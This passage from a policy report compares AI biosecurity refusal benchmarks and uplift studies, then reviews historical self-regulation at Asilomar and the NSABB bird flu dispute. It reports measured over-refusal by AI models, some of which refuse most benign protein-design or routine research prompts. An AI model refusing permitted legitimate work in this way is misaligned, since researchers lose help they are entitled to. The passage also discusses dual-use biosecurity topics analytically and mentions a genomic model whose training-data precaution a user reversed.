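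*RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) uses fixed rules rather than a panel to set the risk level of 141 protein-design prompts. The prompts come in 47 groups of three, and within each group only the target protein changes. A human protein with no biosecurity flag counts as benign, while a protein from an organism on certain official lists counts as borderline or dual-use. Across 19 models, overall refusal rates ranged from 0.1 per cent for Llama 3.3 70B to 94.6 per cent for Kimi K2.6.

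A high refusal rate was a poor guide to good judgment. Kimi K2.6 refused 95.3 per cent of the dual-use prompts but also 91.5 per cent of the benign ones, so it barely distinguished between them. Grok 4.20 refused 81.7 per cent of the dual-use prompts and only 3.0 per cent of the benign ones. The difference between the two rates, known as Youden's J, is 0.038 for Kimi and 0.787 for Grok. Claude Opus 4.7 refused 76.6 per cent of the benign prompts, up from 33.3 per cent for Opus 4.6, with no gain on the dual-use prompts because both models refused all of them.

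| | BioTIER | BioSecBench-Refusal | RefusalBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Material | 542 prompts | 107 agent tasks | 141 protein-design prompts |
| Who set the expected response | 15 specialists and a consensus review | 14 specialists and an internal review | Fixed rules from official lists |
| Systems tested | 52 models | 16 combinations of model and software | 19 models |
| Refusals of risky material | 5.6–96.4% | 1–62% | 0–100% |
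| Refusals of harmless or routine material | 0–24% | 7–74% | 0–91.5% |

The three teams disagree about what a model ought to refuse. A published example from RefusalBench asks for a protein that binds to a bacterial toxin. Weidener and colleagues class this request as dual-use and count a refusal as a correct detection when they calculate Youden's J. A published example from BioSecBench-Refusal asks for small proteins that bind to a snake toxin. Wintermute and colleagues class this request as routine because it resembles antivenom development. The toxins differ, but the design tasks are nearly the same, and a model that refused both would gain credit on RefusalBench and lose it on BioSecBench-Refusal.

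Measured over-refusal depends just as much on which harmless prompts are chosen. Claude Opus 4.7 refused about 21 per cent of the harmless prompts in BioTIER and about 77 per cent of the benign ones in RefusalBench. In BioSecBench-Refusal, Opus models were again the strictest, and one combination refused 74 per cent of routine tasks. Marshall and colleagues conclude that over-refusal is a problem in only a minority of models, while Wintermute and colleagues see real harm to legitimate research. Both conclusions fit their own data, because general questions about biology and the daily tasks of a bioengineer are different samples of harmless work. A company that consulted only one team would get a misleading idea of how much its models over-refuse.

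The teams also differ on whether a correct line exists. Marshall and colleagues want developers to converge on a shared definition of dangerous content as a minimum standard. Wintermute and colleagues say that a test can't prescribe one correct pattern of refusals, because the acceptable level of risk depends on human values and on who is using the model. The two positions are partly compatible, because developers could agree on a small core that every model refuses and still set the rest of the boundary to suit their users. But the core might be very small. Of the 398 prompts that BioTIER's specialists thought a model should refuse for the general public, all 52 models consistently refused only ten.

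### What a consensus leaves out

A researcher can test whether specialists agree by asking them to label the same requests separately and counting how often their labels match before any discussion. Neither expert panel's paper gives such a count in its main text. Marshall and colleagues describe three rounds of review but not how many prompts the reviewers disagreed on or how many they dropped. Wintermute and colleagues say that their specialists reviewed the tasks internally but give no rate of agreement. Weidener and colleagues report a high average agreement score of 0.887, where 1 is perfect, but it measures agreement among three AI models classifying whether a response was a refusal. Weidener and colleagues leave the question of whether the model should have refused to future work with independent experts.

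A consensus requirement can make agreement look much stronger than it is. Suppose three reviewers judge a borderline prompt independently, and each has a 70 per cent chance of saying that a model should refuse it. All three will say "refuse" about 34 per cent of the time and "answer" about 3 per cent of the time, so they will initially disagree on the other 63 per cent of such prompts. The panel must then persuade the minority, rewrite the prompt or discard it. The finished test will contain only prompts on which everyone agrees, and the hardest cases, where a company most needs advice, are the most likely to be missing.

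Persuading the minority can be good if someone knew a fact that the others had missed, but the minority may also give way because of seniority or a shared employer. The BioTIER paper credits seven authors with writing, reviewing and approving prompts, and all seven work at SecureBio, although anonymous specialists also wrote prompts. Marshall and colleagues acknowledge that classifying prompts involves subjective judgment about risk thresholds. They also report that several AI firms helped pay for the test's development and that funders had no role in its content.

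One of BioTIER's findings shows why the missing numbers matter. A single theme accounted for 42 to 45 per cent of the prompts that the four strictest models answered when they should have refused, and most of the 52 models answered every prompt in it. Marshall and colleagues call the theme a blind spot and withhold its name for safety. They may well be right, but developers may instead have considered the theme and decided that it wasn't very dangerous. A blind spot would be the better explanation if all the reviewers had independently marked those prompts as dangerous. If the reviewers were divided at first, the models' answers might reflect a reasonable difference of opinion.

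When specialists disagree about u, the way their estimates are combined can also change the result. In the first invented case, the break-even value is one in 100,000. Suppose that nine specialists out of ten put u at one in a million and the tenth puts it at one in ten thousand. By majority vote, the model should answer. But the average of the ten estimates is slightly above one in 100,000, so under the decision rule it should refuse. A panel that reports only its majority view would hide the one estimate that changes the result. If the panel reported that estimate, the company would still have to judge whether the tenth specialist knew something the others didn't or was simply a pessimist.

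Specialists may disagree about which requests an AI should refuse, as they have when reviewing scientific manuscripts and in a split vote of the NSABB, the US government's biosecurity advisory board. A better procedure would have specialists label requests independently and record their reasons before discussing them. They could keep the disputed requests in a separate set and tell the company how opinion divided on each category. Whoever sets the tolerance for risk could then decide the disputed categories.

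### Why specialists still dispute the uplift

Much of the worry about u goes back to the Virology Capabilities Test, which Götting and colleagues published in April 2025. It contains difficult troubleshooting questions about virology laboratory work, including dual-use methods, and test-takers must pick every correct statement from a list. Zhang, Knight and colleagues report in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) that the leading model did better than 94 per cent of expert virologists, even on questions in the experts' own areas. That model was OpenAI's o3, and according to Weidener and colleagues the other leading models ranked between the 61st and 89th percentiles.

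Developers have released several generations of stronger models since then. Only 6 per cent of the virologists were left to outperform, so comparing models with individual experts can no longer show much progress. Marshall and colleagues note that by May 2026 Anthropic was applying strict safeguards to Claude Opus 4.8 because the model could plausibly help people with basic technical training to pursue known biological weapons. Anthropic did not think that the model gave experts comparable help with new ones.

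Models that score like o3 are hard for specialists to judge. Zhang and colleagues warn that even experts may soon be unable to evaluate a model's performance reliably. A virologist who can't tell whether a model's answer to a hard question is right also can't say how much it would help an attacker. The score doesn't measure that help either, because a model can do well on written questions without enabling its users to do anything new.

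Two studies from February 2026 measured what people could do with a model's help, and their results appear to conflict. Zhang and colleagues gave novices biology problems to solve on a computer, allowing up to 13 hours for the longest. Some novices had access to models from 2025, such as o3 and Claude Opus 4, while the others had only the internet. Access to the models raised average accuracy from about 5 per cent to over 17 per cent. Zhang and colleagues describe this as 4.16 times more accurate, but that figure is a ratio of the odds of a correct answer. On the Virology Capabilities Test, novices with models scored 27.7 per cent, novices without them 5.1 per cent, and experts with only the internet 22.2 per cent. Nearly 90 per cent of the participants with models gave no sign of trouble with the safeguards.

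Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested whether language models help novices do biology work in a real laboratory. They randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet and leading models, with the models' safety classifiers turned off. Over eight weeks, the participants attempted five tasks that together represent the work of producing a virus, using a type common in gene therapy. The main measure was completion of the three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with models completed them (5.2 per cent), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6 per cent), a difference that could easily be due to chance.

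The laboratory trial did not show that uplift is zero. People with models had higher success rates in four of the five tasks and did better at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the team tracked. Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks in a later analysis and estimated that access to models made success about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. So few people finished the core tasks that the trial had only a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

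The two studies are compatible if they measured different stages of an attack. Suppose, for illustration, that an attacker needs both a sound plan and successful laboratory work, and that a model raises the chance of a sound plan from 5 to 17 per cent. The model then adds 12 percentage points to the attacker's chances if the laboratory work always succeeds, but only 0.6 points if it succeeds 5 per cent of the time. A specialist who thinks knowledge is the main obstacle will therefore estimate a much larger u than one who thinks it is practical skill, and each can cite a careful study. Hong and colleagues found some support for the second view. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, perhaps because video shows manual technique better than text does.

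Specialists also disagree about which groups to compare. Both studies tested novices, but a trained biologist can spot a model's mistakes and ask better questions, and might gain more from it or need it less. The benefit also depends on what other sources people have. Zhang and colleagues found no benefit from models on one long virology task, and suspect this was because everyone had received the key scientific paper at the start. An attacker who already had the right paper might also gain little.

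Those alternative sources include other models. DeepSeek-V3.1 answered 379 of the 398 prompts that BioTIER's specialists wanted models to refuse for the general public, although the test didn't check whether its answers were accurate. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* puts the most capable closed models only about four months ahead of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. On that estimate, a leading company's refusal to answer a question may prevent uplift for months rather than years, unless open models refuse it as well.

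Specialists also misjudged the outcome of the laboratory trial. Before it ended, subject-matter experts and superforecasters predicted what share of participants would complete the core tasks. The median forecast was 12 per cent without models and 27 per cent with them, but the actual results were about 7 and 5 per cent. Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that the superforecasters were more accurate than the experts in biosecurity or virology. The specialists' knowledge of which steps are difficult did not apply well to novices either. Beginners found growing cells much easier than Hong and colleagues had expected, and the full set of procedures harder than their expert advisers had suggested.

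Virologists may still know something about u despite one poor forecast. Few of them have watched untrained people attempt this work alone, and a panel could learn from the result. After seeing it, most forecasters slightly lowered their estimates of the risk of a large human-caused outbreak. But the episode is a reason to ask specialists for ranges, record their predictions, and add people with forecasting experience to any panel that estimates uplift.

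Larger trials would help only up to a point. If none of the 77 people with models had completed the core tasks, the result would still have been compatible with a true success rate of nearly 4 per cent. The decision rule requires distinguishing one in ten thousand from one in a million, which no trial of practical size can do directly. By the time a trial's results appear, companies will also have released newer models. Specialists will have to extrapolate from the steps researchers can measure to a catastrophe nobody can ethically test, and they will continue to disagree about how.

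## Self-regulation by scientists: the Asilomar conference and its successors

Self-regulation means that the people who do the work also set its limits. The best-known case in biology is the February 1975 conference at Asilomar, California, where about 150 people, nearly all molecular biologists, agreed on how to restart experiments they had voluntarily stopped. Admirers cite it as proof that scientists can restrain themselves, while critics say the profession settled a public question in private.

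### The pause of 1974

The experiments involved recombinant DNA, which researchers make by joining DNA from different organisms. *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (Fredrickson, 1991) traces the worry to 1971, when Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University, was planning to combine bacterial genes with a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters. Robert Pollack, a microbiologist, telephoned Berg to object that the hybrid would end up in *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Berg consulted other scientists and postponed that part of the work. By 1973 a newly isolated enzyme had made splicing much easier, and scientists at a summer conference voted to ask the US National Academy of Sciences to study the hazards. The Academy put Berg in charge of the study.

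In July 1974, Berg, Baltimore and nine colleagues published a letter in *Science*, *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, asking scientists everywhere to join them in deferring two types of experiment. One type would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or a new ability to make toxins. The other would link DNA from animal viruses, including tumour viruses, to DNA that copies itself independently, which might help the viral DNA spread. They also asked the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of biomedical research, to set up an advisory committee, and called for an international meeting early the next year. They admitted that their concern rested on "judgments of potential rather than demonstrated risk".

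Many scientists protested, but according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*, everyone observed the moratorium. That is impressive, although the pause was in some ways easy to keep because it lasted only seven months, covered a narrow set of experiments, and had been endorsed by several of the people best able to do those experiments, who had signed the letter. Compliance was worse with a more open-ended promise from the same period. An NIH committee agreed to share certain hybrid viruses with outside researchers who signed a memorandum about the hazards, but Fredrickson records that a number of them did not honor it.

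### Who came to Asilomar

Berg took suggestions for the guest list but made the final choice himself. About 90 guests were American and 60 came from twelve other countries, and Fredrickson describes them all as part of molecular biology's elite. Sixteen journalists could attend if they filed nothing until the meeting ended. Four lawyers also attended. One of them, Roger Dworkin, later wrote the sharpest account of the meeting, *Science, Society, and the Expert Town Meeting* (1978), in which he calculates that scientists outnumbered policy experts by about thirty-five to one.

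The most vocal scientific opponents of the research stayed away, although the organisers had invited them. The activist group Science for the People instead sent an open letter, which the conference never formally discussed. The group argued that molecular biologists could not wisely regulate the field alone and that the pause should continue until the public had a say.

The guest list also left a gap in expertise. When one working group presented its proposed rules, the British bacteriologist Ephraim Anderson asked its members to raise their hands if they had handled organisms that cause epidemics. They sheepishly admitted that they had too little experience of this. A French participant, Philippe Kourilsky, later regretted the absence of ecologists. Other specialists therefore knew more than the technique's inventors about how an escaped microbe might behave. The organisers partly conceded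 this in Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1975), *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules*. They wrote that little was known about how laboratory bacteria survive outside the laboratory, and that molecular biologists did not usually study it.

### Matching precautions to risk

The participants' main idea was that the strictness of containment should match the estimated risk of the experiment. They set out four levels.

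| Level | Example of an experiment | Main precautions |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal | Joining DNA from bacteria that already exchange genes in nature | Laboratory coats, no eating or smoking, prompt disinfection |
| Low | Joining DNA from bacteria that do not normally exchange genes | No pipetting by mouth, restricted access, safety cabinets for work that creates aerosols |
| Moderate | Putting DNA from mammals or animal viruses into bacteria | Gloves, negative air pressure, host bacteria that grow poorly outside the laboratory |
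| High | Work that could create a severe danger to staff or the public | Air locks, showers on leaving, treated waste, rigorously tested hosts |

Some experiments were too dangerous for any of these levels. The participants deferred the cloning of DNA from highly dangerous pathogens and of DNA containing toxin genes. They also deferred large-scale work, in more than ten litres of culture, with recombinant DNA that could make harmful products.

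The weakened host bacteria were the most inventive part of the scheme. Sydney Brenner, a molecular biologist from Cambridge, led a session on designing microbes that could not survive outside the laboratory, and some participants stayed up that night sketching a safer virus for carrying genes. Berg and colleagues expected such designs to make experiments safer by many orders of magnitude. Scientists who disliked a restriction could now work to make it unnecessary, which a researcher refused by an AI model usually can't do.

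The organisers drafted the final statement overnight and handed it out at 8.30 on the last morning, with a deadline of noon. Participants shouted amendments too fast for others to write them down. Only four or five people voted against the statement as a whole, among them James Watson, who had signed the 1974 letter, and Joshua Lederberg, who complained that the organisers were railroading the group. Stanley Cohen, another signer of the letter, objected that he could not support a text without seeing its wording. Dworkin thought the opponents' absence contributed a good deal to the near-unanimity, as did three days of living and eating together under pressure to agree. The vote is decent evidence that most leading molecular biologists could accept the rules, but much weaker evidence of agreement among everyone qualified to judge them.

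### From a conference statement to federal rules

The statement had no binding force of its own. The day after the conference, NIH's new Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee met for the first time and adopted it as interim rules for federally supported laboratories. Pure self-regulation had lasted about seven months, and from then on NIH, which funded the research, backed the rules. NIH turned them into its Guidelines in 1976.

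Scientists kept much of the work of applying the NIH Guidelines. NIH gave a large share of oversight to institutional biosafety committees, which review proposed experiments at universities and other research institutions. In some places the public wanted a larger part, and Cambridge, Massachusetts, convened its own citizens' board. The Guidelines also had a gap that remains today. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026) points out that they apply only to institutions that accept NIH grants, so a company without NIH funding can treat them as voluntary.

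Berg and colleagues had intended the rules to start strict and change as evidence came in, and broadly they did. In 1977, participants at a meeting in Falmouth concluded that there was no serious risk of the standard laboratory strain of *E. coli* becoming a dangerous gut pathogen. NIH first relaxed the rules substantially at the end of 1978. By 1995, researchers had done millions of experiments with no documented harm to public health, and most such work in the United States was unregulated (Berg and Singer, 1995, *The recombinant DNA controversy*).

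This record supports Asilomar less than it might seem. Fredrickson, who was NIH director when the Guidelines came out, argues that a fair judge should ignore the fact that none of the feared hazards appeared, since nobody could have known that in 1975. The absence of those hazards also limits what we can learn from the case. The scientists showed that they could accept precautions and then loosen them, but they never had to permanently give up a valuable line of research because it had proved dangerous.

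NIH now proposes to replace the Guidelines. The draft policy in its *Request for Comment* (2026), open from August to 19 October, would extend oversight from engineered DNA to biohazards in general, including natural pathogens, toxins and prions (misfolded proteins that cause brain disease). An institution that receives any NIH money would have to apply the policy to all its biomedical research within that scope, whoever funds it.

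The draft sorts research into three tiers. NIH and the local committee would both have to approve the riskiest or least certain work, such as experiments on new agents with no recommended containment level. The full local committee would review most of the rest, and one member or a small group could approve low-risk projects. Each committee would need at least five members, including two from outside the institution to represent the surrounding community, and nobody could vote on a project in which they had a stake. Institutions would post minutes and incident reports online and notify NIH of serious incidents within 24 hours. By comparison, when Anthropic consulted outside experts on its biology classifier, it published neither their names nor their advice. Full minutes of such a discussion could create an information hazard, but the draft allows redactions, and a company could redact its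 minutes too.

### Critics and organisers

Even Dworkin, who thought Asilomar a poor model, admired much about it. The organisers had paused their own work, alerted the public and let in the press, at some risk to their standing with colleagues. They also acted quickly, and the first federal rules came twenty months after the summer conference of 1973. Dworkin could hardly imagine any policy forum meeting earlier in a technology's life.

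He still thought it had come too late. By 1975 the technique existed and people were excited about it, so nobody at the conference seriously considered whether the research should happen at all. The agenda was narrow in other ways. Apart from one talk on the Monday, the organisers set aside a single evening for law, ethics and policy, and they ruled questions on these subjects out of order until then. They left out biological weapons altogether. Rice University's *Biotechnology governance entreaties released, echoing legacy of 1975 recombinant DNA guidelines* explains that people at the time thought the recent Biological Weapons Convention had largely settled the matter.

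The organisers also had a stake in the outcome, since they wanted to return to their experiments, and money was beginning to matter as well. In November 1974, Stanford had applied for a patent on the basic techniques, based on work by Cohen and Herbert Boyer, both of whom had signed the letter. Boyer went on to co-found the biotechnology company Genentech. Without accusing anyone of bad faith, Dworkin argued that scientists who regulate scientists will always face the charge of being foxes guarding a chicken coop, and that they can't disprove it even when they have judged fairly.

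Participants wanted to avoid legislation throughout the meeting. Alexander Capron, another of the lawyers, recalls in a report by Michigan Public (2025) that the lawyers warned the scientists that if they did not take the lead, less informed and less sympathetic people would. Dworkin frightened the scientists by telling them that they might be personally liable for injuries, and advised them to err on the side of overregulating themselves. Several drafters later told him that the session had greatly influenced the statement. If so, the fear of outside control probably made the rules stricter. This complicates the usual criticism of self-regulation, because it suggests that self-regulation can work reasonably well while a legislature is visibly ready to replace it. It also gives little reason to expect the same restraint once the threat has passed.

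Berg and Maxine Singer, a fellow organiser, replied to the critics twenty years later. They said they had deliberately left ethics and law off the agenda, partly for lack of time and partly because applications such as the genetic engineering of humans were still speculative, while the danger to public health seemed urgent. They counted avoiding restrictive national legislation among the successes, because guidelines could change quickly as knowledge grew. They also thought the public debate had helped build consensus for the measured approach that many scientists supported.

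The reply about timing is fair for human genetic engineering but not for weapons, which were hardly speculative in 1975. Berg had been less confident during the controversy. According to the magazine Distillations, he told a television interviewer in 1977 that speaking out had been right at the time, but that he was unsure whether he would do so again.

### The anniversary meeting of 2025

Around 300 people met at Asilomar in February 2025 for a meeting called The Spirit of Asilomar and the Future of Biotechnology. The organisers had tried to invite a wider range of people than had attended the original conference. According to *If Anything Can Happen, It Certainly Will* in the Los Angeles Review of Books, a fifth of those attending were younger researchers, and the participants also included social scientists, activists, members of Indigenous populations and people from China and the Global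 South. However, an attendee whose account appears on the campaign site GMWatch wrote that most participants effectively worked in biotechnology.

The wider group published 27 separate appeals, which it called entreaties, rather than one joint statement. Participants drafted and revised entreaties over three months and published those that at least 10 per cent of attendees, or about thirty of the 300, had endorsed. This method reflects opinion more honestly than a show of hands, but it gives a government or a company much less to act on, since an entreaty could be published even if nine in ten attendees declined to endorse it.

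One entreaty, endorsed by more than 100 researchers, called for keeping AI systems from being used for "deliberately harmful applications such as bioweapons development". Biological weapons, which the 1975 organisers had excluded, were now a central subject. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Biotechnology* (Bromberg, Altman and colleagues, 2025) acknowledges that developers have yet to build or properly test many of the safeguards it discusses. Its proposals include internationally harmonised regulations and incentives, and a system of access levels modelled on laboratory biosafety levels.

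According to Rice University, participants discussed the case of Evo 2, an AI model trained on genetic sequences. Its developers had left viruses that infect humans out of the training data as a precaution. Within a month of publication, a user had added such data back and posted the altered model online. In 1974, most of the few people able to do the experiments had agreed to wait, but the Evo 2 team's precaution depended on people who had made no such agreement.

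### Tiers for biological data

A smaller group has since turned the general appeal into a proposal about data. *Biological data governance in an age of AI* (Bloomfield, Black and colleagues, *Science*, February 2026) proposes that governments and research funders restrict access to a narrow set of pathogen data and review the restrictions regularly. Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* reports that more than 100 researchers endorsed this framework, but the *Science* article says they endorsed the earlier appeal. Getting researchers to agree that AI should not help build weapons is much easier than getting them to agree on which datasets to restrict.

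The companion paper on securing pathogen data sets out five Biosecurity Data Levels.

| Level | Data it would cover | Proposed access |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The vast majority of biological data | Open |
| 1 | General data on viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms | Managed access with usage logs |
| 2 | Traits such as host range, in viruses that could cause pandemics in animals | Verified identity |
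| 3 | Traits such as transmissibility, in viruses likely to infect people | Approval of the intended use, inside a secure computing environment |
| 4 | Changes that make potential pandemic viruses spread more easily, cause worse disease or evade immunity | Screening beforehand, with further security controls |

The rules would apply only to newly created data, since nobody can withdraw what is already online. They would lift restrictions on data about pathogens causing a significant ongoing outbreak, when fast sharing can save lives. Bloomfield and colleagues call the levels preliminary. The levels are based on the assumption that a model needs laboratory measurements of what viruses do to learn the most worrying skills. But some models already predict viral fitness from sequences alone, and further progress of that kind would mean the levels have to be revised.

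Bloomfield and colleagues propose a procedure that involves scientists but does not give them the final say over their own projects. They consider it "likely inappropriate" to leave the whole process to scientists, because past oversight gave too much authority to people who were not objective about the research. The lead researcher would classify a project's data before collecting any. An institutional or regional committee would then review the classification by a guaranteed deadline, and a researcher who disagreed could appeal to an independent body. An independent Pathogen Data Board, with members from AI, biology, biosecurity, law and ethics, would write the rules and review the most concerning experiments.

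The right to appeal comes from experience with NIH committees that control access to human genetic data. Those committees can take months to decide, and scientists have found some of their decisions arbitrary and difficult or impossible to challenge. Researchers are in a similar position when an AI model refuses their requests.

Bloomfield and colleagues also want rules that leave little to subjective judgment. They criticise existing policy for relying on whether an experiment is "reasonably anticipated" to make a pathogen more infectious, yet they use the same phrase to define their own levels 1 to 4. They expect the Board to replace it with specific viral families, data types and quantities. Until it does, two careful committees could assign the same dataset to different levels.

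### Virologists as users of AI models

Some conditions of 1975 also hold for AI models. A few companies build the most capable ones, so an agreement among them is conceivable, although models that anyone can download are only months behind. The hazard is also uncertain, so it is sensible to start strict and loosen later, as Anthropic roughly did with its biology safeguards in 2026. But the scientists of the 1970s could test whether a weakened bacterium survived outside the laboratory. No similar experiment can settle how dangerous an AI model is, because that depends largely on what people intend to do with its answers.

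The greater difference is that the signers of the 1974 letter controlled the hazard. They could keep their promise because they ran the experiments themselves. Virologists do not make the AI models they use, so they cannot pause or retrain them. The counterpart of Asilomar would be a meeting of AI developers to limit their own products, with virologists as guests. NIH also could not enforce a virology society's advice as it enforced the 1975 statement, because AI companies do not depend on its grants.

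As users, scientists may also have less to lose from strict rules than the Asilomar scientists did. The 1975 rules bound the people who wrote them, which gave outsiders some reason to believe that they took both the danger and the burden on research seriously. Virologists on a panel that set a refusal boundary might well have trusted access themselves. They could then vote for a strict boundary that would mainly restrict students and small laboratories. A company could reduce this problem by including researchers without special access on the panel.

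Biologists still produce the new data that specialised biological models depend on, so they could restrain themselves much as Berg's group did. General-purpose models are a harder case, because withholding new data would not stop them from explaining a method already in print. Jassi Pannu, who co-wrote the proposal, told Axios that off-the-shelf versions of ChatGPT and Claude were not the concern behind it.

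## Expert advice to government: the US biosecurity board (NSABB)

The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB) has advised the US government on dual-use research since 2005. It has knowledge and standing, but the government makes the decisions. An AI company could give virologists the same role without giving up any control over its refusal boundary, so this is the kind of involvement a company is most likely to offer. The board's hardest case was a dispute over two papers on bird flu.

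### Origins and powers

The board grew out of the anthrax letters of October 2001. The US government responded to the letters by putting billions of dollars into defence against bioterrorism. Much of the money went to research on pathogens, and some of that research might have helped an attacker. *Biosecurity Panel Flailed in Oversight of Mutant Bird Flu*, a 2012 account that Scientific American reprinted from *Nature*, reports that scientists were anxious to show they could police this work before somebody else did. Congress turned to the National Academies, and a panel under the geneticist Gerald Fink published *Biotechnology Research in an Age of Terrorism* in 2004.

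The panel called for a national advisory board and named seven "experiments of concern" that deserved close scrutiny. These are experiments that would make a vaccine ineffective, give a pathogen resistance to useful drugs, make it more virulent, make it spread more easily, change which species it can infect, help it escape detection, or help someone turn it into a weapon. Because the list describes results, a reviewer has to predict what an experiment will produce.

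The board's first members took office in June 2005. In 2007 they defined dual-use research of concern (DURC) as work that could reasonably be expected to produce results that others could directly misuse to threaten public health, agriculture or the environment. They wanted researchers and local committees to do most of the screening.

The board has little power. Epstein (2025) notes in *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens* that it had no legal authority to stop a publication or demand changes. Under the 2024 charter, reproduced in NIH's *National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB)*, the US health secretary appoints up to 25 voting members and chooses the chair. An employee of NIH, which funds much of the research in question, approves or calls every meeting and prepares the agenda. The charter budgets about $147,000 a year for the board,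 plus a fifth of one employee's time.

### The two bird flu papers

By 2011 the H5N1 bird flu virus had killed more than half of the few people known to have caught it, but it did not spread from person to person. NIH had funded research into whether it could evolve to do so. Two of the funded teams, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin and Tokyo, made altered viruses that spread through the air between ferrets, which flu researchers use as a model for people. Fouchier sent a paper to *Science* and Kawaoka one to *Nature*. Ehrlich (2014), a retired judge who was on the board, recalls in *H5N1* that White House security staff saw the manuscripts and took their concerns to the health department, which asked the board for advice.

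The manuscripts reached the first members on 12 October. After five and a half weeks, hundreds of emails and more than 24 hours of conference calls, the board recommended on 21 November that the journals publish the conclusions but omit the details needed to repeat the work. Only approved scientists and health officials would receive those details. The vote was unanimous, according to *Biosafety, biosecurity, and bioethics*, and the board had never before advised withholding anything. The government announced the advice on 20 December.

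In January 2012 Fouchier, Kawaoka and 37 colleagues agreed to stop this kind of research for 60 days, and later extended the pause to about a year. Like the signers of the 1974 letter on recombinant DNA, they paused their own experiments, but they kept defending the work as safe and important, and presented the pause as a way to let the public debate settle.

In February the World Health Organization held a meeting in Geneva, where 22 scientists and health officials from 11 countries called for full publication, as *One Study, Two Paths* reports. Most of those attending were academic flu researchers. The health department then asked the board to meet on 29 and 30 March to look at revised manuscripts. This time the members present voted unanimously to publish Kawaoka's paper in full, and 12 to 6 to publish the data, methods and conclusions in Fouchier's after some clarifications. The health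 secretary agreed on 20 April, according to NSABB's *U.S. Government Policies, Materials and Activities*. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper on 2 May, and *Science* published Fouchier's in June.

### Why members changed their minds

NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) gives the official reasons. The majority concluded that the revised papers would not help anyone do harm in the near term, because the genetic changes did not seem to produce a virus that was both highly dangerous and able to spread through the air. They also thought the data could help health officials watch for threatening strains, and that withholding them could damage international cooperation against pandemics.

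The six dissenters read the same manuscript by Fouchier and thought it would help an attacker immediately, since the altered virus appeared to be as dangerous as the original. They also doubted the benefit, because the changes that arose in the laboratory might not be the ones that arise in nature, and looking for them could distract from more important ones. In terms of the refusal rule set out earlier, the two groups disagreed about both the uplift and the benefit, even though they had heard the same speakers for two days.

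By March, the board's options had changed as well as the evidence. Francis Collins, the director of NIH, told the members that export rules and other countries' freedom-of-information laws made it impossible to set up, in any reasonable time, a system for sharing the details selectively. That left the choice of publishing Fouchier's paper in full or not publishing it at all. Ken Berns, a member, attributed the reversal partly to this, saying "they found out they couldn't make redaction work". Paul Keim, the acting chair, and several other members said afterwards that they would still have preferred controlled access.

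The new evidence probably explains the vote on Kawaoka's paper, since even the dissenters accepted that its strain was less virulent and so less of a threat. It explains the vote on Fouchier's less well. Keim said even the twelve who voted to publish were uneasy about how dangerous the virus was, and some may have chosen the option they disliked less. David Relman, a microbiologist who voted against, said no new data had reassured him and he had too little time to assess results nobody had yet peer reviewed.

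Another dissenter, the public health researcher Michael Osterholm, wrote in a leaked letter to NIH that the meeting's agenda and speakers were "designed to produce the outcome that occurred", although he said he was not suggesting a sinister motive. According to CIDRAP News' *NSABB member says officials stacked deck for board's H5N1 decision* (2012), he complained that the experts who discussed how easily others could repeat the work did similar research themselves and would be affected by the decision. Osterholm directs the centre that publishes CIDRAP News.

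Amy Patterson, NIH's associate director for science policy, answered Osterholm point by point. CIDRAP News' *NIH rejects charge it slanted the H5N1 agenda for NSABB* (2012) reports that she denied any bias and pointed out that members had received the draft agenda on 21 March and that Osterholm had sent no comments. She answered the complaint about missing independent experts by saying that the members were themselves experts chosen for their impartiality. Her reply is fairly convincing about NIH's intentions, but the agency that had funded the experiments still drew up the agenda for judging them.

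Patterson's point about expertise is also open to question. In *Restricted Science*, Ben Ouagrham-Gormley and Fye (2014) argue that some members had too little experience with influenza viruses to see which details mattered, and that the board never interviewed the people who did the laboratory work. Like Osterholm, they thought the board lacked evidence on how easily others could repeat the experiments, but they suspected it had overestimated the danger. Arturo Casadevall, a microbiologist on the board, had disliked the idea of redaction until the expert analysis in the autumn convinced him that the work was too easy to repeat. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley and Fye reply that published methods leave out skills that take years to acquire. In an unrelated experiment they describe, two researchers worked side by side with the same reagents, and one had 2,000 successes while the other had 20.

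### Advice at the last minute

Relman complained that the board had encountered the issue "at the eleventh hour and fifty-ninth minute". Both projects involved at least two of the seven experiments of concern, because they changed which species the virus could infect and made it spread more easily. Yet the panel that recommended such research to NIH in 2006 had focused on laboratory safety. Robert Webster, one of its members, said concerns about misuse "didn't really surface".

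By the time the board saw the manuscripts, the altered viruses existed and Fouchier had presented his results at a conference in Malta. The board could still affect who read the methods, but it could no longer ask for a safer experiment or make the funding depend on a plan for communicating the results. Ehrlich thought the funders and researchers should have considered both while designing the studies.

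The board had proposed early screening in 2007. The proposal still had no official response in late 2011, according to *Why has Not There been More Research of Concern?*, and Scientific American attributes the delay to scientists' resistance to cumbersome new procedures. The dispute over the two bird flu papers led the government to act on 29 March 2012, while the board was discussing the revised versions. Its first DURC policy told federal agencies to review research they funded if it involved any of 15 pathogens and toxins and might have any of seven effects, most of them familiar from the 2004 list. Epstein points out that the policy would have caught both bird flu projects at the proposal stage.

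### From the 2014 pause to the 2024 policy

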